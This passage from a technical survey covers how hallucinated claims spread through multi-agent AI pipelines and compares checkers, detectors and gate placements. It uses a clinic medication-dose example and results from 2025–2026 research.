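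The agents also had more information than those in the clinic. Each one received the original question and all the earlier outputs, and the questions concerned subjects that are well covered in models' training data. An agent that read a false statement about photosynthesis could recognise it as false. The model that writes the clinic's letter can't check what the doctor said about apixaban unless somebody gives it the transcript.

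### Sharing reasoning can correct and mislead

Developers often let models share their reasoning so that one can catch another's mistakes. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right answer wrong. They had three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer medical exam questions independently. Then, for pairs in which only one copy was right, they let one copy revise its answer after seeing the other's work.

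| What the revising model saw | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 7% | 98% |
| The other's final answer | 39% | 80% |
| The other's full reasoning | 80% | 42% |
| Full reasoning, with instructions to verify its claims step by step | 57% | 67% |

Full reasoning corrected far more wrong answers than the final answer alone, but it also led the model to abandon more than half of its right ones. Instructions to verify claims made the model more likely to keep its original answer, which also meant fewer corrections. These changes had little effect on estimated accuracy over all the questions, which rose from 69.3% before the exchange to 70.9% after full reasoning.

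The benefit of the exchange therefore depends on how often the other model is right when the two disagree. At the rates for full reasoning, the revising model gains on average if the other model is right in more than about 42% of these disagreements. Below that, it would do better to keep its own answer.

In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) measured how models' answers changed after they read another model's reasoning. On cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 started at 60% accuracy and Gemma-2 at 88%. After reading Gemma-2's reasoning, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. On networking questions, Phi-3 started at 84% and Gemma-2 at 91%. After reading Phi-3's reasoning, Gemma-2 corrected five wrong answers and changed six right ones to wrong. All the models tested are small, and Phi-3 and Gemma-2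 are also old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

### Finding the step where an error began

Once a false claim has spread, someone has to find its source, or the pipeline will produce the same error again. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested how well models can find the source. They collected 693 records of agents at work, averaging 7.6 steps, of which 443 ended in a hallucinated answer. They define the responsible step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the final answer right. In the clinic, that step is extracting the medicines list.

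The researchers gave 13 models the full records. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated cases, while random guessing would have found 8.7%. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them. Longer records were also harder. GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of records with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with 11 or more.

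Reading the record one step at a time raised GPT-5's overall result from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. The improvement suggests that some of the difficulty comes from searching a long record after the fact, when later steps already make the error look consistent.

The trained annotators also found the task difficult, initially agreeing on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases even with reference solutions. The benchmark is harder than everyday use because the researchers removed records on which four models all gave the same verdict. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better.

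### When errors grow and when they fade

*MemDoctor* gives the clearest evidence on what decides the outcome, because it varied the information available to the model. A distorted memory raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points over the control when no other record supported the right answer, but by 10 points when other records or stored images still supported it.

The other experiments fit this pattern. Rodrigues's travel agents could compare a teammate's destination with the one in their task, and nearly all of them reported the conflict. Li and colleagues tested medical questions that both models had initially answered wrong. Sharing full reasoning led to the right answer in fewer than 0.5% of these cases, compared with 2.5% for a second attempt with no message. More discussion is unlikely to correct an error if none of the models has the right answer.

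Errors tend to grow when agents reuse each other's messages over many rounds, when the false claim starts with an agent that many others read, and when later agents can't see the original source. They tend to fade when later agents are instructed to report conflicts and can either see the source or draw on independent knowledge of the subject. A one-way pipeline avoids this repeated reuse but often removes the source, so it can pass a false claim through intact without amplifying it.

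For the clinic, the obvious change is to give the models that write the summary and the letter the transcript as well as the medicines list, so that they could notice that the doses differ. They might still copy the list, since Li and colleagues' model abandoned more than half of its correct answers after reading a wrong argument. The pipeline therefore also needs a step that only compares the list with the transcript.

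## How a checker tests a claim against evidence

To compare the clinic's medicines list with the transcript, a checker splits the text into claims, finds the evidence for each claim, decides whether the evidence supports it, and reports the exact words at fault.

This procedure became well known in 2023 through FActScore, which splits a model-written biography into single facts and looks each one up in Wikipedia. Two other methods from that period use no outside evidence. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question from a model and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Chain-of-Verification has a model write questions about its own draft and answer them separately. Huang points out that both methods can miss errors, because a model can repeat a common misconception in every sample and its answers to its own questions come from the same memory as the draft.

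### One sentence, four claims

Suppose the clinic's letter reads, "Please continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heartbeat). During the visit, the doctor kept the apixaban at 2.5 mg twice a day and didn't mention why the patient takes it.

| Claim | Evidence in the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient should continue apixaban | The doctor keeps the drug | Supported |
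| The dose is 5 mg | The doctor gives the dose as 2.5 mg | Contradicted |
| The patient takes it twice a day | The doctor gives the same frequency | Supported |
| It treats atrial fibrillation | Nothing | Unsupported |

The checker should report "5 mg" as the error and show the line that contradicts it. It should handle the diagnosis differently, because "unsupported" does not mean "false". The patient may well have atrial fibrillation, and the evidence may be in an older record the checker never received. A system that treated every unsupported claim as false could remove a correct diagnosis from the letter.

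vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, keeps the two results apart in its detector, HaluGate. The detector gives a contradicted claim a severity of 4 and an unsupported one a severity of 2. If a factual question comes with no source to compare the answer against, the system labels the answer as unverified.

### How splitting and searching go wrong

A checker that treats the whole sentence as one claim may approve it because the drug and the frequency match. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system repeatedly made this error, approving statements with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them.

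Splitting a claim too finely can also remove details needed to check it. "The dose is 5 mg" no longer names the drug, so a 5 mg dose of another medicine in the transcript would appear to support it. To avoid this, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the small pieces to search for evidence but scores that evidence against the full original claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved results when each part had its own matching evidence and the system judged the parts reliably. When the evidence was coarser or the judgements were unreliable, splitting made no difference or made results worse.

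The search can also return a misleading passage. If the patient said "I used to take five", a search for "apixaban" might find that line and miss the doctor's decision. Or the doctor might have said that the dose would go up to 5 mg if the next kidney test was normal. The words "up to 5 mg" support the list when taken alone, but the full sentence does not, because the increase depends on the test. *The Warrant Gap* treats such cases as a separate kind of failure, which its method does not solve.

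Missing evidence has the opposite effect and makes correct claims look invented. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond Document Grounding* when they built a test for AI-written code. Correct code often uses a function defined in another file, and a checker given only one file cannot tell whether that function exists. The researchers therefore added the missing definitions to the evidence. The clinic's checker may similarly need more than the transcript. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks AI-written clinical text against the patient's electronic health record.

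### Contradictions and omissions

Some detectors catch most invented claims but miss most contradictions, the kind of error in the clinic. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) describes a small detector that hides each word of a text in turn and looks for a match in the source. If even the best match is weak, the detector marks the word. It caught 76% to 83% of the text that had no basis in the source, but only 16% to 18% of the text that contradicted it.

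The method produces this gap because an invented fact resembles nothing in the source, while a contradiction closely resembles the passage it contradicts. In one example, a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws in the source but urged them in the summary. The detector missed the error because the surrounding words were so similar. It would probably miss "Apixaban 5 mg" for the same reason.

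Large language models seem much better at this, at least when researchers have planted the errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), model checkers examined chains of reasoning and identified contradictions in 100% of attempts and hallucinations in 95.6%, but omissions in only 28.4%. An omission leaves no words to test, so to find a medicine missing from the clinic's list, a checker would have to take each medicine in the transcript and look for it in the list.

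### Finding the exact words

Pointing to the exact words saves the reader time, because a mark on the whole apixaban sentence would leave four claims to look up. It is also harder than deciding whether a sentence contains an error. Researchers usually score it with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In HaluGate, a small model marks doubtful words, and a second model compares each marked phrase with the source. In vLLM's example, a tool returns the correct facts about the Eiffel Tower, but the answer gives 1950 as the construction date and 500 metres as the height, and the detector marks both errors. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and vLLM reports an F1 of 59% for the first model. By the same figures, that model misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its marks are false alarms. The second model can remove false alarms,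 but it cannot catch errors that the first model missed.

Scores were lower still in a test that covered many kinds of text. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people had marked hallucinated passages, giving 6,461 test texts that range from summaries to translations. Of the seven detection methods tested, the best had an average F1 of 0.518 for locating the hallucinated words. GPT-5-mini, given only instructions, scored 0.498 on that task and 0.691 when it only had to identify the sentence containing them.

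Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. When Huang and Lane used a generous test that counted any overlap as a success, GPT-5-mini found 7,542 of the 10,066 marked passages, a recall of 74.9%. On average, the model included 23 extra words when it marked too much and left out 31 when it marked too little.

The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 to explain the 2,524 misses. It attributed 64% of them to human labelling errors, meaning that the marked passage did not fit the label. If those passages are not hallucinations, the detector was right to ignore them, and its recall is higher than it looked:

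| Assumption about the misses | Real hallucinations | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All the human labels are right | 10,066 | 74.9% |
| Half of GPT-5.4's corrections are right | 9,258 | 81.5% |
| All of GPT-5.4's corrections are right | 8,451 | 89.2% |

The higher figures are optimistic, because GPT-5.4 examined only the misses. Removing wrong labels from the misses can only raise recall, while any wrong labels among the 7,542 successes still count as successes. No human expert checked GPT-5.4's decisions. GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as the detector, so it may have misread some passages in the same way and wrongly dismissed those misses. Most of the remaining misses were subtle, such as a summary that generalised too far or added a small unsupported detail.

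### Fixed rules

The simplest checker is a program with fixed rules. It can check whether a cited court case exists, or whether every number in a summary appears in the source. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Song (2026) used AI tools to draft much of *When Does a Second Model Help?*, then checked every reference against bibliographic databases and looked up the unresolved ones by hand.

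Rules also work well for misreported numbers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that read a research paper's abstract and reported an improvement of 6.2%, although the abstract gave 2.8%. A language model caught the mistake, but a program that searched the abstract for "6.2" would have caught it too.

A rule can easily fail on the clinic's dose. A program that searches the transcript for "5 mg" will find those characters inside "2.5 mg" and approve the wrong dose. A better rule would compare the full number, but it would still need to match "two and a half milligrams" to "2.5 mg", and it could not distinguish an old dose from a new one.

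### Small trained detectors

Developers can also train a small model on texts in which the errors are already marked. Such detectors are fast. HaluGate typically adds 76 milliseconds to a response, and it runs on an ordinary processor. But their accuracy depends heavily on how closely the text resembles their training data, as these F1 scores from SHAM-Bench show:

| Detector | Questions about a supplied text | Open questions | Biographies | Summaries |
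|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.469 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.833 | 0.324 | 0.198 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5-mini, instructions only | 0.603 | 0.402 | 0.525 | 0.495 |

RAGTruth is a collection of model-written answers and summaries with the errors marked, and it supplied all the test questions in the first column. Both trained detectors do far better than GPT-5-mini on those questions, but GPT-5-mini does better than both on open questions and biographies.

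A detector can also carry over the error rate of its training data to the texts it checks. Another detector in the same test, PsiloQA, was trained on a set in which 96% of examples contained a hallucination. It flagged far too much in texts where errors were rare, and scored only 0.072 on the questions about a supplied text. It would also flag too much in a hospital's notes if most of them were correct.

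On computer code and tool output, the trained detectors come out ahead. Tool output here means the text that a program returns to an agent, such as a test result or a list of files, and a typical error is reporting the wrong version or count. Kovács and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and compared it with gpt-oss-120b, a model about 60 times larger that had only general instructions:

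| Text checked | Trained detector, F1 | gpt-oss-120b, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| Software documentation | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.817 | 0.658 |

On code, the large models often marked correct new lines as unsupported because those lines did not appear in the existing files. The user had asked for new code, so the checker has to compare it with the request as well as the files. With instructions written for the task, the large models did slightly better, and the best scored 0.216. MiniCheck-7B, a detector built for documents, caught every wrong answer in the code test, but only half of the answers it marked were wrong. Marking every answer would have worked just as well, because about half of all the answers contained an error.

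The trained detector's lead may be smaller in practice because it learned from the same kind of artificial errors that make up most of this test. A model produced these errors by making small changes to correct answers. However, *HalluPeer* (2026) offers some evidence that such training carries over to real mistakes. A detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 real hallucinations that annotators identified in 1,161 reviews of scientific papers.

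However, its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, and each real error was in a different review, the detector flagged about 250 sound reviews along with the 20 faulty ones, so only about 7% of the flagged reviews had a real error.

### The same model asked again

The easiest checker to set up is the model that wrote the text. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this setup with six small open models. Each model answered questions about medical images, then judged its own answers in a new conversation with the image still available. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

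Each of the six models also judged wrong answers from the other five, with the authorship hidden, and all six were more likely to accept their own. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had written it. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

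Hiding the original answer did not solve the problem. When the models reworked the same questions from scratch, they gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. Asking a narrower question helped more. The researchers had the model name a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

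*VeriHarness* (2026) explains why the same model can still be useful as a checker. A writer has to produce the whole document, while a checker can focus on one disputed claim and look up the source again or redo a calculation. In the clinic, asking "Is this list correct?" may lead the model to agree. A better check would give it only the transcript, ask which dose of apixaban the doctor decided on, and compare the reply with the list. The models in Jin and colleagues' study were small and worked with images, so larger models that check text may do better.

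### Why different models make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the checker may not prevent shared mistakes, because two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. If 5 mg is the more usual dose of apixaban in that text, both will tend to produce it when the transcript is unclear. They can also make the same mistake when both rely on the same incorrect source, such as an error in the clinic's medicines list.

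Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models agree when they are wrong. On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common. The paper also found that a model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

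The pattern also appears in specialist work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so majority voting sometimes rejected a correct answer.

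Models' errors are also correlated when they make forecasts instead of choosing from multiple-choice options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but removing the suspect questions barely changed the result.

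For a checker, what matters is how often the second model would repeat the first one's error instead of exposing it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, take the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong and calculate

share with the same wrong answer = (share where both are wrong) × (share of those where they agree)

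Suppose both models are wrong on half of these questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of that half. They then share a wrong answer on 30% of the questions. On the other 70% their answers differ, which at least gives someone a reason to check them.

Tieman and Markou also tested whether choosing less similar models helps. They estimated how differently 38 models write by measuring how well a program could compress their responses together, after adjusting for length and the characters used. They then formed groups of five models and took a majority vote in each. The most varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally accurate models chosen without regard to variety. The gain is modest, and it comes from exam-style questions that don't require comparing a text with a source.

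### What a second model adds

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models as writers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If 70% of all answers are right and 80% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 10 percentage points. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker in a different family.

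Stronger models were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve those from other families. The gains from self-checking may be small partly because recent models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers.

Song's experiment is closer to the clinic's task because the reviewers had to find errors in documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song had five errors planted in each. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

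GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer, so the difference does not prove that variety was the cause. On the documents where Song could compare the two pairings, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. The mixed pair's result also came from one of the better combinations of runs, and Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output.

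The two models still missed many of the same errors. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. If their successes had been independent, they would have found about 96.

A second model can also raise false alarms when it knows less than the writer. Song's keyword search found 136 cases in which a reviewer had apparently marked a real feature or tool as non-existent. A medical checker could make the same mistake with a drug approved after the checker's training ended, unless it has a current list of medicines.

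## Where in the pipeline a check catches most

A checker can only compare a claim with evidence it still has, so it may catch an error at one handover and miss it at the next. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect in a pipeline that writes financial reports. They conclude, "When you verify matters more than whether you verify." Their experiments give good reasons to check early but don't show that timing matters more than method.

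### One wrong figure and four agents

The pipeline has four agents, and each reads only the previous agent's output. The Researcher copies figures from a company's filings, and the Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them. The Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words. The Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency, without access to the filings.

The paper's example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, which the Researcher gives as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion:

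| Agent | What its output contains | How to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs of $71.2 billion | Look up one number in the filing |
| Analyst | A rise of 8.3% over the year before | Look up two numbers and redo the calculation |
| Writer | A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion, with supply chain disruptions as the cause | Also check whether the filing gives that cause |
| Reviewer | Approval of a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" | The same as for the Writer |

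A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. The true figure would be about 4% lower than that. One wrong number has turned a fall into a rise, and the Writer has given a reason for the rise.

To see how often this happens, Singh and Pawar took 140 questions about real company filings from FinanceBench and planted 346 wrong numbers in the Researcher's answers. They moved amounts up or down by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checkers then examined every agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with a list of reference values.

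| Output checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Each checker's catch rate fell most at the Analyst's step, where plain figures become calculations, and fell further when the Writer turned these into prose. The Reviewer made little difference. The program's results overstate how well it would do in practice, because its reference values included the Researcher's answers from before the errors were planted, which no real pipeline would have.

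Some of the decline probably occurs simply because the Writer has limited space and leaves some numbers out. The percentages count all 346 errors at every step, including those a checker can't find because the numbers are gone. When Singh and Pawar later ran the pipeline on a different model with no checks, 39.3% of the planted numbers were missing from the final report. The harm may remain, though, since a report that omits the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% rise is still wrong.

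A better judge would help only up to a point. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's output to four more models, again without the filings, and recall ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. The models caught 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. Costs of $71.2 billion are plausible for Boeing, so a judge can't detect the error without the filing.

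### Gates at every handover

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three versions. One had no check, one ran the number-matching program once after the Reviewer, and one ran it as a gate at each of the three handovers.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
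| Reports without a planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates clearly worked, but they differed from the end check in both their place in the pipeline and their ability to correct errors. When a gate found a wrong number, it attached a correction and an instruction for the next agent to use the right value. The end check could only record errors, because no agent came after it. Since it never changed a report, the 2.3-point gap between the end check and no check can only come from chance differences between runs.

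A fair test of timing would let the end check make corrections too, but Singh and Pawar did not run one. That version would probably do much better than 58.4%, because in the earlier experiment the program still caught 67.1% of the planted errors in the Reviewer's output.

Correcting errors early would probably still be better. If an end check replaces $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion, the 8.3% rise and the supply chain problems stay in the report unless the system also rewrites them. If a gate corrects the figure before the Analyst uses it, the Analyst can calculate the right change and the Writer won't have to explain a false rise.

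### Why the gates' results don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for the share of errors that survives a row of gates:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Here s is the share of errors that a given gate misses. The gates after the Researcher, the Analyst and the Writer caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, so the formula gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the gates miss errors independently. But the three gates together caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the prediction. The gates run the same program with the same reference values, so when one can't match a number, the others usually can't either. Together, the gates after the Analyst and the Writer added only 1.5 percentage points to the share of errors caught by the gate after the Researcher.

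The 10.6% of errors that passed the gates and the 16.2% that survived are different outcomes, though the paper attributes the difference between the figures to rounding and number formats. Some errors that no gate caught dropped out of the report anyway, and agents kept some that a gate had caught.

The catch rates also understate how well late gates worked, because they include errors that were no longer in the text when the gate ran. Only 24.6% of the planted numbers were still there when the gate after the Writer ran. The last column below divides each gate's catches by the count of planted numbers still present, assuming every catch was one of those numbers.

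| Gate after | Planted numbers still in the text | Caught, of all 346 | Caught, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | About 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | About 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | About 43% |

By this count, calculation barely affects the program's recall, which drops sharply when the figures are turned into prose. The paper's statement that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the last gate is based on the count over all 346.

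Singh and Pawar advise developers to prioritize the gate after the Researcher, and say it is worth more than the other two combined. That is true for finding errors, but less clearly so for removing them. This gate caught 75.4% of the planted numbers, but 70.2% still appeared in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without gates. Some may have appeared only because the Analyst mentioned the correction. If the numbers had dropped out after that point at the same rate as in the pipeline without gates, about 46% would have reached the final report, not 16.2%. Much of the reduction seems to have come from the later gates, which repeated corrections that the Analyst had not applied. This estimate is rough because the experiment did not test any gate on its own.

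### The cost in quality

The quality score fell from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with gates. The judge scored reports on internal consistency and had no access to the true figures, so it could score a smooth report with a false figure of $71.2 billion higher than one that left the figure out.

In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate intervened (32.7%), the wrong number disappeared but the right one never replaced it. Only one intervention was a false alarm about a correct value. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value from the source directly into the next agent's input instead of relying on the agent to follow a note.

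How much the gates lower report quality is uncertain. Reports with the gates scored 0.23 points below those with no check (4.16) and 0.51 points below those with the end check (4.44). The end check changed nothing, so chance alone can move the score by 0.28 points.

The experiment also suits the program unusually well, because every error was a number someone had changed by a large amount, and the program treats any value within 2% of the reference as correct. It would catch the clinic's doubled dose if it had the right reference, but it would miss a letter with "stop apixaban" instead of "continue". Both pipelines also ran on models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at applying a correction.

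### When the last step needs the check

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, tested the placement of checks more directly and reached a different order of priority. They planted faults at every step of more than 100 pipelines for reasoning, mathematics and programming. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable.

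Their rule is to check the last step, then the first, and then the middle steps with the most inputs. With the same checkers and budget, it gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Singh and Pawar planted all their errors after the first agent, so they didn't measure errors that the Writer or Reviewer might add. The tasks also differ, since a later step can often redo a calculation or rework code, but an agent without the filing cannot recover Boeing's true costs. Both problems arise in the clinic, where the model that writes the letter can't recover the dose from the summary and can also make new mistakes.

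Checking several steps slows a pipeline down. Sherlock reduces the delay by letting later steps start while the checker is still working, and it goes back if the checker changes the result. This cut the time to a fully checked answer by up to 48.7%. A clinic could likewise start drafting its letter during the check, as long as nobody sends it before the check ends.

### Checking every step against the original evidence

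A gate at every handover achieves little if each one compares a text only with the text before it. CHARM, a system that Mishra (2026) describes in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, avoids this by comparing each step's output with the documents that the pipeline retrieved at the start. It also measures how far the meaning drifts between steps and whether the model's confidence rises without good reason. It then combines the three warning scores, each between 0 and 1:

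score = 0.4 × (conflict with the evidence) + 0.4 × (drift) + 0.2 × (unexplained confidence)

At 0.55 or above, the pipeline stops and tries to repair the error, for example by searching again or returning to an earlier step.

Mishra planted errors in 1,500 runs of a pipeline built on GPT-4o. CHARM caught 89.4% of them within one step of where they began, and wrongly stopped 5.3% of clean runs. It reduced wrong final answers by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for SelfCheckGPT, which examined only the final answer. But SelfCheckGPT doesn't use the retrieved documents, so these figures compare different methods as well as different positions in the pipeline.

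In the clinic, these weights would let some wrong doses through. Even when a conflict between the list and the transcript is certain, it adds only 0.4 to the score. "Apixaban 5 mg" and "apixaban 2.5 mg" are so similar that drift would add almost nothing, and the pipeline would continue unless the confidence warning was also strong. For a dose, a conflict with the source should trigger the gate by itself.

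CHARM did less well on natural errors than on planted ones, raising a warning in 38 of 50 runs that had gone wrong naturally. The other 12 errors arose only in the final step, which supports Ro and colleagues' case for checking the end as well.

### Deciding in advance what must be true

A gate also needs criteria to test against. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VERIMAP, a system in which the model that divides up a task also writes the conditions that each step's output must meet. Some conditions are short programs, and others are questions for a model to answer. An output passes only if it meets every condition. If it fails, the step gets up to three attempts before the system makes a new plan.

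The baseline was a general checker that had the same tools and each step's instructions and context, but no conditions written in advance. GPT-4.1 planned the steps, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini carried them out.

| Task | GPT-4.1 alone | Steps without a checker | General checker | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Hard programming | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
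| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Both systems check after every step, yet their results on programming and mathematics differ by about 12 points. This is evidence against the idea that timing matters more than method. However, VERIMAP also passes its results along in named fields, which may explain part of the gain.

The advantage depends on having conditions that a program can test. Hard programming tasks had about 14 such tests on average, while questions about documents had almost none and were checked by asking a model instead. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VERIMAP answered 64.6% of the document questions correctly, compared with 79.0% for the general checker and 84.4% for Claude alone.

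The conditions must also compare the output with the source. The clinic's 5 mg would pass a test that the dose is a number, or that apixaban tablets come in that strength. The useful condition is that the dose matches the doctor's final decision in the transcript.

### Handovers that keep the source attached

Another approach is to preserve the evidence with a typed handover, in which a step passes on named fields instead of free text. The clinic's entry could have one field for the dose, one for the transcript sentence it came from, and one for whether anyone has checked it. The dose might still be wrong, but a checker at any later step could see the doctor's words beside it. Singh and Pawar mention this alternative but did not test it.

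Free text tends to lose such details. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, had models summarise conversations for the next agent and scored from 0 to 1 how well two kinds of content survived. Facts such as times and names scored near 1 even in a 25-word summary. Phrases that limited those facts, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only", scored about 0.80 in ordinary summaries and 0.57 in the short ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, found a similar loss with safety requirements, which handovers repeatedly weakened into caveats. Every requirement survived when the system passed it on directly.

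*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured the effect of adding one field to what a model passes to the next step. Models received sets of web pages that repeated one claim, all of which traced back to one unreliable source. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak sourcing in 97 of 100 cases. It then wrote a briefing for the next step, which had to answer from the briefing alone, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict as a separate field reduced that number to 3.

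Passing the verdict to the next step unchanged mattered more than its format, since a fixed English sentence worked as well as a data field. Claude Opus's verdicts were all correct, and four cheaper models given those verdicts presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

Later steps rely on a handover field even when it is wrong, so an error there can do as much harm as a correct value prevents. When a weaker model labelled unreliable claims as independently supported, the models that read the labels presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases. Wang and colleagues found the same with a field that listed who was allowed to see private information. A correct list prevented all leaks in 48 tests, but a corrupted one led to 44 leaks. Fields in a typed handover therefore need to be checked when a model fills them in.

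### Before the evidence disappears

These results suggest placing a check after the step that produces a claim and before the step that removes the evidence for it. Evidence may be lost when a calculation replaces its inputs with a result, a summary drops a qualification, or a handover omits the source. In the clinic, the most valuable check compares the medicines list with the transcript before the summary step. If the pipeline passes the transcript along with the list, a second check can compare the finished letter with the transcript and catch anything the last two models added.

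Errors are also hard to catch once a claim is stored in memory, because later sessions usually read the stored entry without the conversation behind it. *HaluMem* (2025) reports that errors build up while memory systems extract and update entries, and then spread to the answers. Singh and Pawar recommend a check before every write to memory, though their own pipeline had no memory.

Current checkers do this job only moderately well. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) asks a model five times how strongly the context supports a new entry, and stores the entry only if the average score is at least 0.7 out of 1. In tests on two sets of real conversations, half of the proposed entries were false, compared with 34.1% of the stored entries in one set and 36.7% in the other. In the first set, the gate stored 15 of the 50 false entries and rejected 21 of the 50 correct ones.

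Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 model-written memories with no planted errors. In one, a model wrote that a person who hoped to found a sports academy "is actively building" it. Three checker models accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method.

The checkers also need more than the passages a memory cites. For almost half of the memories, those passages were not enough support, but a search of the earlier conversation found the missing support in about 60% of these cases. A gate that checked only the cited passages could reject many true memories.

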